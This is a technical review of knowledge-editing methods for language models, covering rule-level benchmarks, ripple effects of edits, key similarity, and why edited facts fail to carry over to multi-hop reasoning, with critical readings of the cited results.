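| Historical | 3,441 | 46,018 | Giorgio Morini played for A.C. Milan from 1976 to 1981 | Which club was he with from 1979 to 1980? |

The historical items are barely rules, because each is a fact about one person with a range of dates. Applying it to the instance only requires checking that 1979 falls within that range.

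In all of these examples, the instance has the same answer as the rule. The model has to recognise that a case falls under the rule and then repeat the answer it learned, which is easier than working out a new one. The benchmark also does not include cases just outside a rule. A model that gave the six-month suspension to every driver, including one at 0.10%, would not lose marks for it.

### Results on Llama-2 7B

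Zhou and colleagues, who developed RTE, tested the editors on a mixture of the three domains. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap.

| F1 on the mixed set | 3 rules: reliability | 3 rules: portability | 100 rules: reliability | 100 rules: portability | All test rules: reliability | All test rules: portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85.9 | 95.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
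| MEND | 29.2 | 24.4 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| LoRA | 50.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| GRACE | 93.3 | 3.9 | 94.0 | 2.2 | 85.8 | 1.9 |
| RTE | 83.0 | 68.7 | 44.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

After 100 rule edits, ROME, MEND and LoRA all score below 15 on both measures. GRACE scores 94.0 on the rules themselves, but only 4.4 when the rules are reworded and 2.2 on their instances. Its lookup table evidently doesn't match a question about a particular driver to the stored rule.

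ROME's score of 95.3 after three rules is the most surprising in the table. It suggests that ROME can carry a rule over to its instances, and that later scores fall because edits accumulate. But the evidence is weak, because the three rules have only about 30 instances in total, and ROME's portability on three legal rules was 5.9. There was also no test of locality, so the model may have been giving the new answers to every question.

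The appendix also raises doubts about the smaller differences. For the three-rule runs, an entire block of scores labeled F1 on historical rules in the main table appears in the appendix as accuracy on medical rules, so at least one label must be wrong.

F1 is also a lenient measure for legal answers because it gives credit for shared words. "Up to three years in prison" and "up to five years in prison" differ by only one word, but that word changes the penalty. On the full legal test, RTE had an F1 of 47.7 on instances but matched the expected answer exactly only 15.2% of the time.

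### Rule-Transfer Editing

Rule-Transfer Editing (RTE) leaves the language model's weights alone and stores each rule outside them in compressed form. It works in three steps.

1. A separate network, based on Google's T5 model, reads the rule and its answer and compresses them into a prefix. This is a set of vectors that acts like 24 extra tokens placed before the question, although no text corresponds to them.
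2. When a question arrives, another network compares it with all the stored rules and blends their prefixes into one, giving more weight to the relevant rules.
3. The system adds the blended prefix to every attention layer of the language model, so that the model can draw on the rule at each stage of processing the question.

After edits for all the test rules (about 945 if the usual nine-to-one split applies), RTE's portability is 39.3, compared with 11.2 for LoRA, the next-best method. The paper's abstract gives this difference of 28.1 percentage points as a gain of 28.1%. By exact match, RTE got 25.5% of the instances and 17.3% of the rules right.

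RTE had practice that most of its competitors lacked. Zhou and colleagues trained its networks on the other nine-tenths of the data, with this objective:

L = L(rule) + 0.1 × L(reworded rule) + 0.1 × L(instances)

Each term is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The last term covers instances derived from the training rules, so RTE learned from tens of thousands of examples how instances in this benchmark relate to their rules. The test used new rules but the same types of question. ROME and GRACE have no such training stage.

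Practice also teaches the model to reply in the benchmark's short phrases, which may account for some of RTE's gain. With the prefix removed, which should leave only the original Llama-2, the score on medical instances was 5.3. Llama-2 was trained on much of the web, which surely includes the fact that warfarin prevents blood clots, so the low score probably reflects how the model phrased its answers.

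Zhou and colleagues did not compare RTE with putting the relevant rule in the prompt as plain text, which would be a fairer comparison. A search system could fetch only the relevant rule, which would address their objection that a long series of edits would need very long prompts. They acknowledge that RTE does not check whether a question needs a stored rule. It therefore adds a prefix to unrelated questions too, and without a locality test nobody knows how often this changes the answer.

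### Reciting a law and applying it

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), an earlier legal benchmark, tests separately whether a model has learned a rule's text and whether it can apply the rule. Annotators hired from law schools altered 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. For each altered article, they also wrote a multiple-choice question about a legal scenario, and the alteration changes the correct answer.

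The table shows the results of fine-tuning all of a model's weights on the new text. The last column is for the original model with the right article in its prompt. All figures are percentages.

| | New article recited exactly after fine-tuning | Scenarios: no edit | Scenarios: fine-tuned | Scenarios: article in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 76.7 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 64.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 92.8 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 49.4 |
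| LegalAID-7B | 93.9 | 37.2 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 0.6 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning broke ChatLaw, but the other three models could then recite most of the new articles word for word. They still answered the scenario questions only about as well as before. Baichuan2, for example, rose from 42.2% to 44.4%, which is four more correct answers out of 180.

The scenario test is noisy. A model that knew the old law and applied it properly should get almost every question wrong before the edit, because the old law gives a different answer. These models got 27% to 42% right, so they were often guessing or misreading the law. Even with the correct article in its prompt, LegalAID reached only 43.9%. Weak legal reasoning explains only part of the failure, because Baichuan2 gained 22 points when the article was in its prompt but only two when it had memorized the article.

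ROME did far worse. After its edits, three of the four models could not answer any scenario questions, and none of them could recite more than 3% of the articles. An article averages 124 Chinese characters, and ROME has to fit all of them into one value vector. The number of edits also mattered. When the researchers edited one chapter at a time in a fresh copy of Baichuan2, ROME scored 35.6% on the scenarios, still below the unedited model.

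A method called Self-Edit was slightly more successful. The model writes questions about each new article, answers them with the article in view, then trains on the results. This raised the scenario score to 46.7% on Baichuan2 but lowered it to 33.3% on ChatGLM3, so practice questions of this kind don't reliably help.

Software allows a cleaner version of the same test, because a program either works or doesn't. In *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024), a model has to learn a change to a function and is tested on new programming problems. One of the invented changes adds a "reverse" option to numpy's argsort function, which returns the order that would sort a list. The benchmark has 161 such changes to 54 Python functions, and 670 problems that call for using them.

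A model scores a point only if its program passes every test with the new function and fails at least one with the old function. The second condition denies credit to programs that solve the problem without using the change. None of the other benchmarks of rules has a check like this.

Fine-tuning small open models on the documentation of the new function didn't help them solve the problems. Fine-tuning on examples of the function in use did, and it worked better than putting the documentation in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that stronger training on examples also damaged the models' other coding abilities more. Together with the legal results, this suggests that training on the statement of a rule mostly teaches a model the statement, and that the model needs examples of the rule in use before it can apply it.

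### One rule in three forms

The other RuleEdit benchmark includes an example of the rule in the edit itself. Zhang and colleagues wrote each of their 80 rules as a formula, a description in words and a worked numerical example. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, kept this design in RuleEdit-200, whose 200 rules come from Wikipedia's mathematics pages and an introductory physics textbook. They used Google's Gemini to write a false version of each rule, and one annotator reviewed the results.

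The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 16 and 9 it is √144 = 12. The edit replaces the product with a sum:

| Form | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | G = √(ab) | G = √(a + b) |
| Description | The square root of the product | The square root of the sum |
| Instance: 16 and 9 | √(16 × 9) = 12 | √(16 + 9) = 5 |

The new rule has consequences that the benchmark doesn't test. A mean of two numbers should lie between them, but 5 doesn't lie between 9 and 16. Someone who accepted the edit would have to give up that belief or stop calling this quantity a mean.

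Two of the benchmark's scores are specific to rules. Rule understanding measures whether the model gives the new rule consistently in all three forms, and instance portability measures whether it applies the rule correctly to numbers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, marks the models' free-text answers.

Some models didn't have a firm grasp of the old rule even before the edit. GPT-J correctly described the geometric mean as the square root of the product, but it gave the formula as a × b and said that the geometric mean of 3 and 4 is 3.5, which is their ordinary average. The edit therefore had no single consistent rule to replace in GPT-J.

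### Early layers for formulas, middle layers for instances

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model handles the three forms in the same place. They repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, but added the noise to the name of the rule, such as "geometric mean".

In GPT-J, restoring layers 2 to 4 helped most for formulas and descriptions, and layers 13 to 15 for instances. The two Qwen models had peaks at about layers 3 to 5 and 12 to 14. In Llama 3 8B, the two peaks were closer together, at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. The strongest effects were always at the last token of the rule's name.

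The pattern holds across four models, but the 1,000 prompts for each form are only 200 prompts repeated five times. Meng and colleagues had traced only statements that the model could complete correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues describe no such filter. If GPT-J gives the wrong formula for the geometric mean, tracing the correct one may provide little evidence of where the model stores its rule.

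Wang and colleagues conclude that the model stores the forms in different layers, but their example suggests another reading. The tracing prompt for the description begins "The geometric mean can be described as", and the prompt for the instance begins "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is". The vectors at the word "mean" are identical in both, because the prompts differ only after that word, so the model holds the same information there for both. The later words use that information differently, and questions with numbers seem to depend on it at a deeper layer. Either reading could justify editing at two depths, although other work casts doubt on whether tracing shows where to edit at all.

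### Distributed Multi-Layer Editing

Wang and colleagues' editor, Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), builds on MEMIT. DMLE computes a joint update for the formula and the description and applies it to the early layers. It computes a separate update for the instance and applies it to the middle layers.

The table shows the main results for two of the four models, as percentages. "Prompt" means in-context editing. The researchers left out locality for the two methods that don't change the weights.

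| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-7B** | | | | | |
| ROME | 95.3 | 35.2 | 50.1 | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT | 97.8 | 51.7 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| GRACE | 95.2 | 1.7 | – | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Prompt | 93.2 | 63.2 | – | 50.6 | 29.1 |
| DMLE | 98.2 | 63.3 | 52.1 | 64.6 | 87.6 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| ROME | 63.7 | 38.3 | 27.2 | 31.4 | 15.6 |
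| MEMIT | 53.5 | 37.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| GRACE | 92.0 | 2.3 | – | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Prompt | 95.2 | 65.2 | – | 38.6 | 28.0 |
| DMLE | 54.2 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 41.2 | 45.9 |

Averaged over the four models, DMLE beats the best competitor by 13.9 points on instance portability and 50.2 points on rule understanding. Results for GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B are similar to those for Qwen2-7B. Llama 3 8B was harder to edit, and on that model DMLE beats the prompt by less than three points on instance portability.

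Locality is poor for every editor in the table. In the GPT-J examples, the edited model still gave the right formula for the area of a circle, but the edit also affected a neighbouring rule with a similar name. When asked for the formula of the arithmetic mean, the model began its answer with "The geometric mean of a and b is".

### How much comes from the choice of layers

The large gap in rule understanding comes mostly from an unequal comparison. DMLE edited all three forms of a rule, while the competing methods, including the prompt method, edited one form at a time, and the table reports their average over the three. MEMIT, for example, might edit only the formula and then be tested on the description and the numbers.

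The competitors' scores show that an edit to one form of a rule carries over poorly to its other forms. On Qwen2-7B, MEMIT gave the new answer to the edited prompt 97.8% of the time but scored only 19.6% on rule understanding.

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time and so helps separate the two causes. The methods in the middle rows all edit the three forms but differ in how and where.

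| | Qwen2-7B: rule understanding | Qwen2-7B: instance portability | Llama 3 8B: rule understanding | Llama 3 8B: instance portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 19.6 | 39.9 | 12.4 | 26.6 |
| Three separate updates, same layers | 82.5 | 50.6 | 42.3 | 35.5 |
| One joint update, same layers | 84.3 | 51.4 | 43.0 | 37.3 |
| Three separate updates, early and middle layers | 84.9 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 40.4 |
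| DMLE | 87.6 | 64.6 | 45.9 | 41.2 |

On Qwen2-7B, DMLE scores 68 points higher than MEMIT in rule understanding. Editing all three forms in the same layers accounts for 63 of those points, and only about five depend on the tracing results. The split is similar on Llama 3 8B, where editing all three forms accounts for 30 of the roughly 33 points gained.

The results for instance portability are more favourable to DMLE. Of the 25-point gain on Qwen2-7B, about 11 points come from editing every form and 14 from the rest of the design. Nearly all of those 14 points appear when the instance update moves to the middle layers. On Llama 3 8B, about nine points come from editing every form and six from the rest of the design.

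Moving the instance update could help for reasons unrelated to where the model stores its rules, such as preventing two updates from overwriting each other. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a single joint update, which avoids the conflict by solving for all three forms together, scored only 51.4%. The ablation doesn't include a stronger test, which would swap the positions by updating instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones. If that version did much worse, it would support the tracing results.

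### New numbers, same answer

Rule understanding is a weak test of DMLE because the edit teaches the model all three forms directly. Instance portability is a better test if its questions use numbers that weren't in the edit.

For the geometric mean, the edit and the test have the same answer. The edit uses 16 and 9, and the test uses 12 and 13. Under the edited rule, √(16 + 9) and √(12 + 13) are both 5, so a model that had only learned to answer "5" to any question about the geometric mean would pass.

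GPT-J seems to have done more than repeat an answer from the edit. After the edit, it answered "sqrt(12 + 13) = sqrt(25) = 5". The step with 25 doesn't appear in the edit, so the model had put the new numbers into the formula and added them. Still, a marker who looked only at the final answer couldn't tell this from repetition. The numbers 20 and 16 would have been a better test, since the edited rule gives 6 and the original gives about 17.9. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 rules reuse an answer in this way.

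Their other worked case is the law of refraction, n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, which the edit changes by replacing both multiplications with subtractions. With n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2, the new rule requires 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.2 − sin θ₂, so sin θ₂ is 0.2. The edited GPT-J gave 0.2, while the true law gives 0.625. But when the researchers reworded the question about the formula, the same model produced a jumble that matched neither law, even though it had got the number right.

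The results therefore only partly support the claim that an edited model has learned a rule. DMLE's 64.6% on Qwen2-7B is good evidence that many edits carry over to new numbers, though repeated answers weaken it somewhat. But the model failed about a third of the time after being edited with the formula, a description and a worked example. A person with the same information and a calculator would rarely fail. The edit also needed someone to supply an instance of the rule. That is easy for a formula but harder for "no bird can fly", because an example about a sparrow doesn't tell you much about how an ostrich escapes from predators.

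### Changing a rule of inference through one case

A more demanding test gives the model a single instance and no statement of the rule. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with patterns of logical reasoning in *Reforming the Mechanism*. In one of their examples, a brain aneurysm shows up on a scan as bleeding or swelling. A model might wrongly conclude that a patient with no bleeding has no aneurysm, although the scan could still show swelling. The researchers correct the model on one such case and test it on others with the same logical form but different subject matter. The model has to label each conclusion as true, false or undetermined.

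In the paper, generality is the score on other cases of the same pattern, and locality is the score on other patterns that the model already handled correctly. The table gives the paper's results for Qwen2.5-3B at three levels of difficulty. REdit is the paper's own method and is different from the two RuleEdits, despite the similar name.

| % correct | Level 1: generality | Level 1: locality | Level 2: generality | Level 3: generality |
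|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7 | – | 53.2 | 45.1 |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 58.4 | 50.1 |
| ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 51.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 64.8 | 55.0 |

Every editor improved on the original model, so correcting one case carries over to some others, but the improvement is modest. At the easiest level, the unedited model got 39.3% of the cases wrong, and ROME removed about a fifth of those errors. ROME might have removed more if more of its edits had worked. It had by far the lowest success rate on the edited case itself, which Lei and colleagues attribute to its changing only one part of the network, while reasoning depends on many.

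They also found a trade-off between generality (reaching other cases) and locality (leaving other patterns alone). Fine-tuning the model on one case with a higher learning rate, which changed the weights more at each step, raised generality but lowered locality. This trade-off is hard to avoid when editing a rule, because the change has to reach cases that have the same form but look quite different, such as a legal example when the edited one is medical, without reaching cases that look similar but have a different form.

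REdit tries to ease the trade-off by training the model before an ordinary LoRA edit, so that cases of the same pattern rely on similar connections inside the network and cases of different patterns rely on different ones. This preparation uses many cases of each pattern, so REdit, like RTE, involves prior training that ROME and AlphaEdit don't. Lei and colleagues partly addressed this difference by preparing the model on only 20% to 80% of the patterns and testing it on the rest. The benefit shrank slightly.

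## What happens inside the network when an edit fails to spread

Benchmark scores show that edits often fail to reach the consequences of a fact or rule, but not why. To find the causes, researchers have measured keys and other internal vectors in edited models, and have trained small models from scratch on invented facts. Some of the causes they found lie in the editing formula, but others lie in how transformers combine facts, and a better formula wouldn't remove those.

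### One change shared among many birds

A ROME edit changes a block's output for one key, k*, and every other key k receives the fraction s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* of that change. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what the formula means for a rule.

Suppose an editor inserts "no bird can fly" at the key for "bird". C is the identity matrix and every key has length 1, so s is the cosine similarity between two keys. The edit moves the output for "bird" by 10 units, and an answer changes from "can fly" to "cannot fly" once the output has moved by more than 5. The keys for "sparrow" and "penguin" both have a similarity of 0.6 to the key for "bird", and the key for "aeroplane" has a similarity of 0.3. The output for "sparrow" therefore moves by 6 units, which is enough to change its answer. The output for "aeroplane" moves by only 3, but a strong enough edit would change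 that answer too.

Suppose the rule has an exception, and no bird can fly except the penguin. No single edit at "bird" can produce this result, because "sparrow" and "penguin" always change by the same amount. A second edit at "penguin" could cancel the 6 units it received from the first. But if "penguin" has a similarity of 0.5 to "sparrow", the second edit also takes 3.6 units from "bird" and 3 from "sparrow", and the model again outputs that sparrows can fly. The table gives the change in each output, assuming a similarity of 0.2 between "penguin" and "aeroplane". The last column shows the smallest change that moves "bird" by 10 and "penguin" by 0 in a single calculation, much as MEMIT handles a batch of edits.

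| Key | Similarity to "bird" | After the edit at "bird" | After a second edit at "penguin" | Both keys solved together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1.0 | 10 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Sparrow | 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Penguin | 0.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 0.3 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Solving for both keys together keeps the rule and its exception intact, but the sparrow ends up just short of 5. The editor could add the sparrow's key to the calculation, then the robin's, but that would mean editing the instances one by one. This illustration covers only one matrix, and in a real model, later layers might still separate sparrows from penguins using other information in their vectors.

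In real models, C isn't the identity, which adds a further difficulty. Suppose keys have two entries, the first shared by all birds and the second specific to the word "bird". The key for "bird" is (1, 1) and the key for "sparrow" is (1, 0). If C were the identity, s would be 0.5. But ordinary text mentions many kinds of bird, so C is larger in the shared direction. If its diagonal entries are 4 and 1, then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and s falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

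ROME's formula minimizes the total change to the model's outputs about other subjects. When an editor moves Messi to another club, this helps keep the output about Neymar the same. But when an editor changes a rule about birds, the formula also limits the change to the output about sparrows, which should follow the new rule. AlphaEdit protects the old outputs even more strictly.

### How similar the keys are in real models

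In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), Hu, Cao and colleagues derived the same fraction and measured it between 128 subjects from CounterFact, in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. Within a model family, the values clustered more tightly around zero in larger models.

This separation between keys helps locality, since an edit to one subject should barely affect another chosen at random. If the keys of a category and its members are just as separate, that would make rules harder to edit, and the problem would get worse as models grow. But Hu and colleagues compared particular subjects with each other, not categories with their members, whose keys may well be closer.

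The large values occur between unexpected pairs of subjects. In the first layer of GPT-J, the fraction was 1.00 between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. It was also 1.00 between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which come from rival companies. Hu and colleagues suggest that the subjects in such pairs have related meanings. Spelling may be a simpler explanation, because the editor takes its key at the last token of the name, and in the first layer that vector reflects little besides the token itself. Both surnames end in "kovsky" and both product names in ".1". The words "sparrow" and "penguin" have no such shared ending, even though both are birds. Editors usually write to deeper layers, where Hu and colleagues found more overlap between subjects.

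Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, compared key similarity with the results of five editors on RippleEdits in GPT-J. On average, an edit correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and broke 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. Breakages became more common as a fact's key got closer to the edited key. Correct updates were most common at moderate similarity and could become rarer when the keys were very close but the right answers differed.

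This may be because the formula gives every nearby key a share of the same change. If an edit moves Messi to Inter Miami, a question about his league has a similar key, so the edit pushes its answer towards "Inter Miami" instead of "Major League Soccer". The rule "No bird can fly" is easier in this respect because the right answer is the same for every species. A mathematical rule is harder because each set of numbers needs its own answer. Huang and colleagues sorted naturally occurring cases without altering the keys, so their results are correlations.

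### Predicting where an edit will spread

If similarity controls the spread, we should be able to predict the spread before making an edit. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* with a measure called GradSim. For each of two facts, they computed the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights makes the answer more likely. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the two gradients.

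Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on RippleEdits. GradSim's correlation with success on related questions was as high as 0.85. Part of this correlation may only reflect whether the original edit worked, because the results fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits. They found no clear correlation for facts that should have stayed the same.

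Their running example changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian, and it goes wrong in three ways:

- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited model still answers "Syria". The gradients of the plain and negated statements are very similar.
- Asked which language he speaks, it may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the edit is closer to the wrong answer than to the right one.
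- Edits to a Chinese-English model in one language mostly fail to carry over to the other, where GradSim is close to zero.

The paper's abstract links all these failures to low similarity, but the negation failure fits the opposite explanation, that high similarity spread the change to a sentence it should not have affected. This is a particular risk with "no bird can fly", which differs from the old rule mainly by a negation.

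*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLaRE, a measure that takes less compute and needs no gradients. It compares the internal vectors of two facts in one middle layer, at the last token of each subject. Across three models and five editors, its rank correlation with the disturbance after an edit was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

These figures don't contradict the earlier result, because Baser and colleagues measured disturbance, meaning how far the model's output moved, whether or not it moved to the right answer. They also chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise a correlation. CLaRE could help an editor decide which facts to check after an edit, but it couldn't predict whether the model will give the right answer for both the sparrow and the penguin.

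### The order of the two steps

Many consequences of a fact involve a second subject. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first find John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied where six models with about 7 billion to 70 billion weights carry out these steps.

They collected 82,020 such questions from Wikidata. For each model, they removed the ones it could answer from only part of the question, such as "The spouse of the performer is". They then copied the internal vector at "Imagine" from a given layer into a separate prompt meant to make the model describe what the vector represents. If the model wrote "John Lennon", it had completed the first step by that layer.

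Lennon, the intermediate answer, usually appeared at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, and Ono, the final answer, appeared at the end of the question in later layers. For questions that the 40-layer Llama 2 13B got right, the intermediate answer appeared at about layer 8 on average and the final answer at about layer 17. The method detected the intermediate answer in only 41% to 78% of cases.

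This order can cause trouble because each layer has its own weights. If the model finds Lennon at layer 15, only later layers can look up his wife, and they may not hold the fact. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which means copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the rest of the network. They applied it to questions that a model had got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately. In 32% to 66% of these cases, back-patching produced the right answer. These figures are upper limits, since they tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked.

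The same problem affects a fact that ROME writes into one layer. He et al. tested this in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Their example question is which country the world's tallest building is in. An edit to the first hop makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the correct answer becomes France. An edit to the second hop moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, so the correct answer becomes Spain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after edits at different depths, with locality on CounterFact in the last column.

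| Layers edited | First hop edited: that fact | First hop edited: two-hop question | Second hop edited: that fact | Second hop edited: two-hop question | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

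Editing early layers works better when the new fact is needed for the first hop, and editing late layers works better when it is needed for the second, as expected from the order of computation. Raw two-hop accuracy understates the advantage of late edits for the second hop, because an edit at layer 20 often fails even on a direct question about the new fact. As a share of accuracy on direct questions, two-hop accuracy for second-hop edits rises from about 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20.

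An editor usually can't know which hop a future question will need, so He and colleagues wrote copies of each fact into several layers, a method they call Redundant Editing. With six copies, the average of the two-hop scores rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of this gain came from edits to the second hop, and the first-hop score fell by five points. Locality dropped sharply to 17.0%, and the model's text became repetitive. They had computed each copy separately on the original model, so each was meant to change the answer on its own.

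The gain may also overstate how much the chaining improved. After an edit to the second hop, the right answer to the two-hop question is the new object, such as "Spain". A model that outputs "Spain" too readily will get this right without chaining, and the low locality suggests that the six copies made such errors common. After an edit to the first hop, outputting the new object, such as "Eiffel Tower", gives the wrong answer.

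A study by He and colleagues measured this error for first-hop edits by removing the new object from the model's possible answers. Of the answers that were correct after the removal, the first-hop answer had been blocking 3% in the unedited model, 30% after an edit at layer 5, and 56% after edits at six layers. The exact figures are uncertain because the case counts behind them don't match the accuracies in the main results.

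Editing a rule resembles editing the second hop. To apply "no bird can fly" to a sparrow, the model has to go from sparrow to bird and then from bird to the new rule. If the model works this way, the early layers where ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J are a poor place to edit the rule. This may help explain why, in the tests on formulas, updates for numerical instances worked better in the middle layers. But the model may have learned directly that sparrows fly, in which case it can answer without using the rule.

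IFMET, the editing method from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, also edits both shallow and deep layers. It uses multi-hop prompts and supplementary data to find and change the knowledge the model uses at each stage of reasoning.

### Why tracing doesn't settle where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports that causal tracing, which is meant to show where a model keeps each fact, is little help in choosing which layer to edit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) summarises the result by saying that the place where tracing locates a fact predicts almost nothing about where an edit will succeed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* also criticises the common practice of confirming a location by editing there, since editing another location might work as well or better.

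Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which gave layers 12, 16 and 20. ROME makes one edit for all wordings, so no single layer would match all three results.

The link between tracing and editing may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two in diffusion language models. In one model, LLaDA, the layers that mattered most in tracing were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers. Neither result gives a way to tell in advance whether tracing will find the best layers to edit in a given model.

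A successful edit also doesn't show that the edited part of the network is where the behavior is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes an edit to only 16 attention heads, which are small units within the attention parts of a model. The edit made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all its weights did, but the paper concludes that this doesn't support the idea that truthfulness is located in those heads.

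This is consistent with the finding that depth matters for two-hop questions. An editor can change a direct answer without finding the old fact, by adding a strong enough signal before later layers read the subject's vector. Many layers allow that, but far fewer let the new fact take part in the next step of a two-hop question.

### A new fact that the model recalls but doesn't use

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for the parts of a network that carry a fact from one step to the next. They gave GPT-2 Large pairs of matching questions, such as who is the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen, and the same question about Lionel Messi. They then estimated how much each connection between the network's parts contributed to the difference in the answers, and kept the few thousand that contributed most. Researchers call such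 a subset a circuit.

Across 100 two-hop questions, feed-forward blocks contributed most in the early layers, up to layer 10. Another group of feed-forward blocks was active around layers 17 to 22, and both feed-forward blocks and attention were active in the last layers. In one example, the circuit for a two-hop question included parts in the middle and late layers that weren't active when the model recalled the second fact alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ROME changes the stored fact but not the route by which the model uses it.

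MCircKE is an editor designed to change both. It finds the circuit for a chain of facts and trains small LoRA additions only on the parts in that circuit. The table compares its percentage of correct answers on MQuAKE with that of CaKE, an earlier editor that creates questions requiring the model to use the new fact and trains it on them.

| | GPT-2 XL: edited facts | GPT-2 XL: multi-hop | GPT-J: edited facts | GPT-J: multi-hop |
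|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, whole model | 52.9 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 9.8 |
| ROME | 61.5 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| CaKE | 76.7 | 40.5 | 85.3 | 56.3 |
| MCircKE | 73.9 | 49.0 | 85.2 | 59.3 |

After ROME edits GPT-2 XL, the model gets 61.5% of the edited facts right but only 12.5% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions. Failed edits account for part of this gap. Some of the questions depend on two or more edits, and if each edit had an independent 61.5% chance of success, two would both succeed only 38% of the time. That is still about three times the 12.5% score, so other causes must contribute.

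An ablation on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large gives better evidence that attention matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the feed-forward blocks, the model got 58.9% of the edited facts and 26.0% of the multi-hop questions right. Training all parts of the model increased recall only slightly, to 61.4%, but increased multi-hop accuracy to 39.3%. MCircKE reached 67.7%, while training a random set of connections of the same size gave 15.1%.

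MCircKE's scores are hard to compare with ROME's because MCircKE builds its circuit from a chained question about the original facts, which gives it advance information about the kind of question that will follow. Someone who edits Messi's club usually doesn't know whether the next question will be about his league, his neighbours or his taxes. In GPT-J, the larger model, CaKE comes within three points of MCircKE without looking for a circuit, so practice with the new fact seems to account for most of the gain there.

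### How the old fact interferes

ROME makes the new answer more probable than the old one but doesn't necessarily remove the old one. He et al. found that after an edit, the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, suspected that these remnants make an edited model return to its old answers. In their example, an edit replaces Obama with Biden as the US president, but the model still names Michelle Obama as the president's wife. To measure how strongly an edited model still favours the old object, they took that object's raw score, before conversion to a probability, subtracted the average score over all tokens, and divided by the standard deviation.

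After ROME edits, GPT-J gave its old answers to multi-hop questions more often, and correct answers less often, in cases with higher values. This correlation doesn't establish the cause, because the model may have learned some chains better than others. The values are also summed over all the edits in a case, so cases with more edits tend to have higher values.

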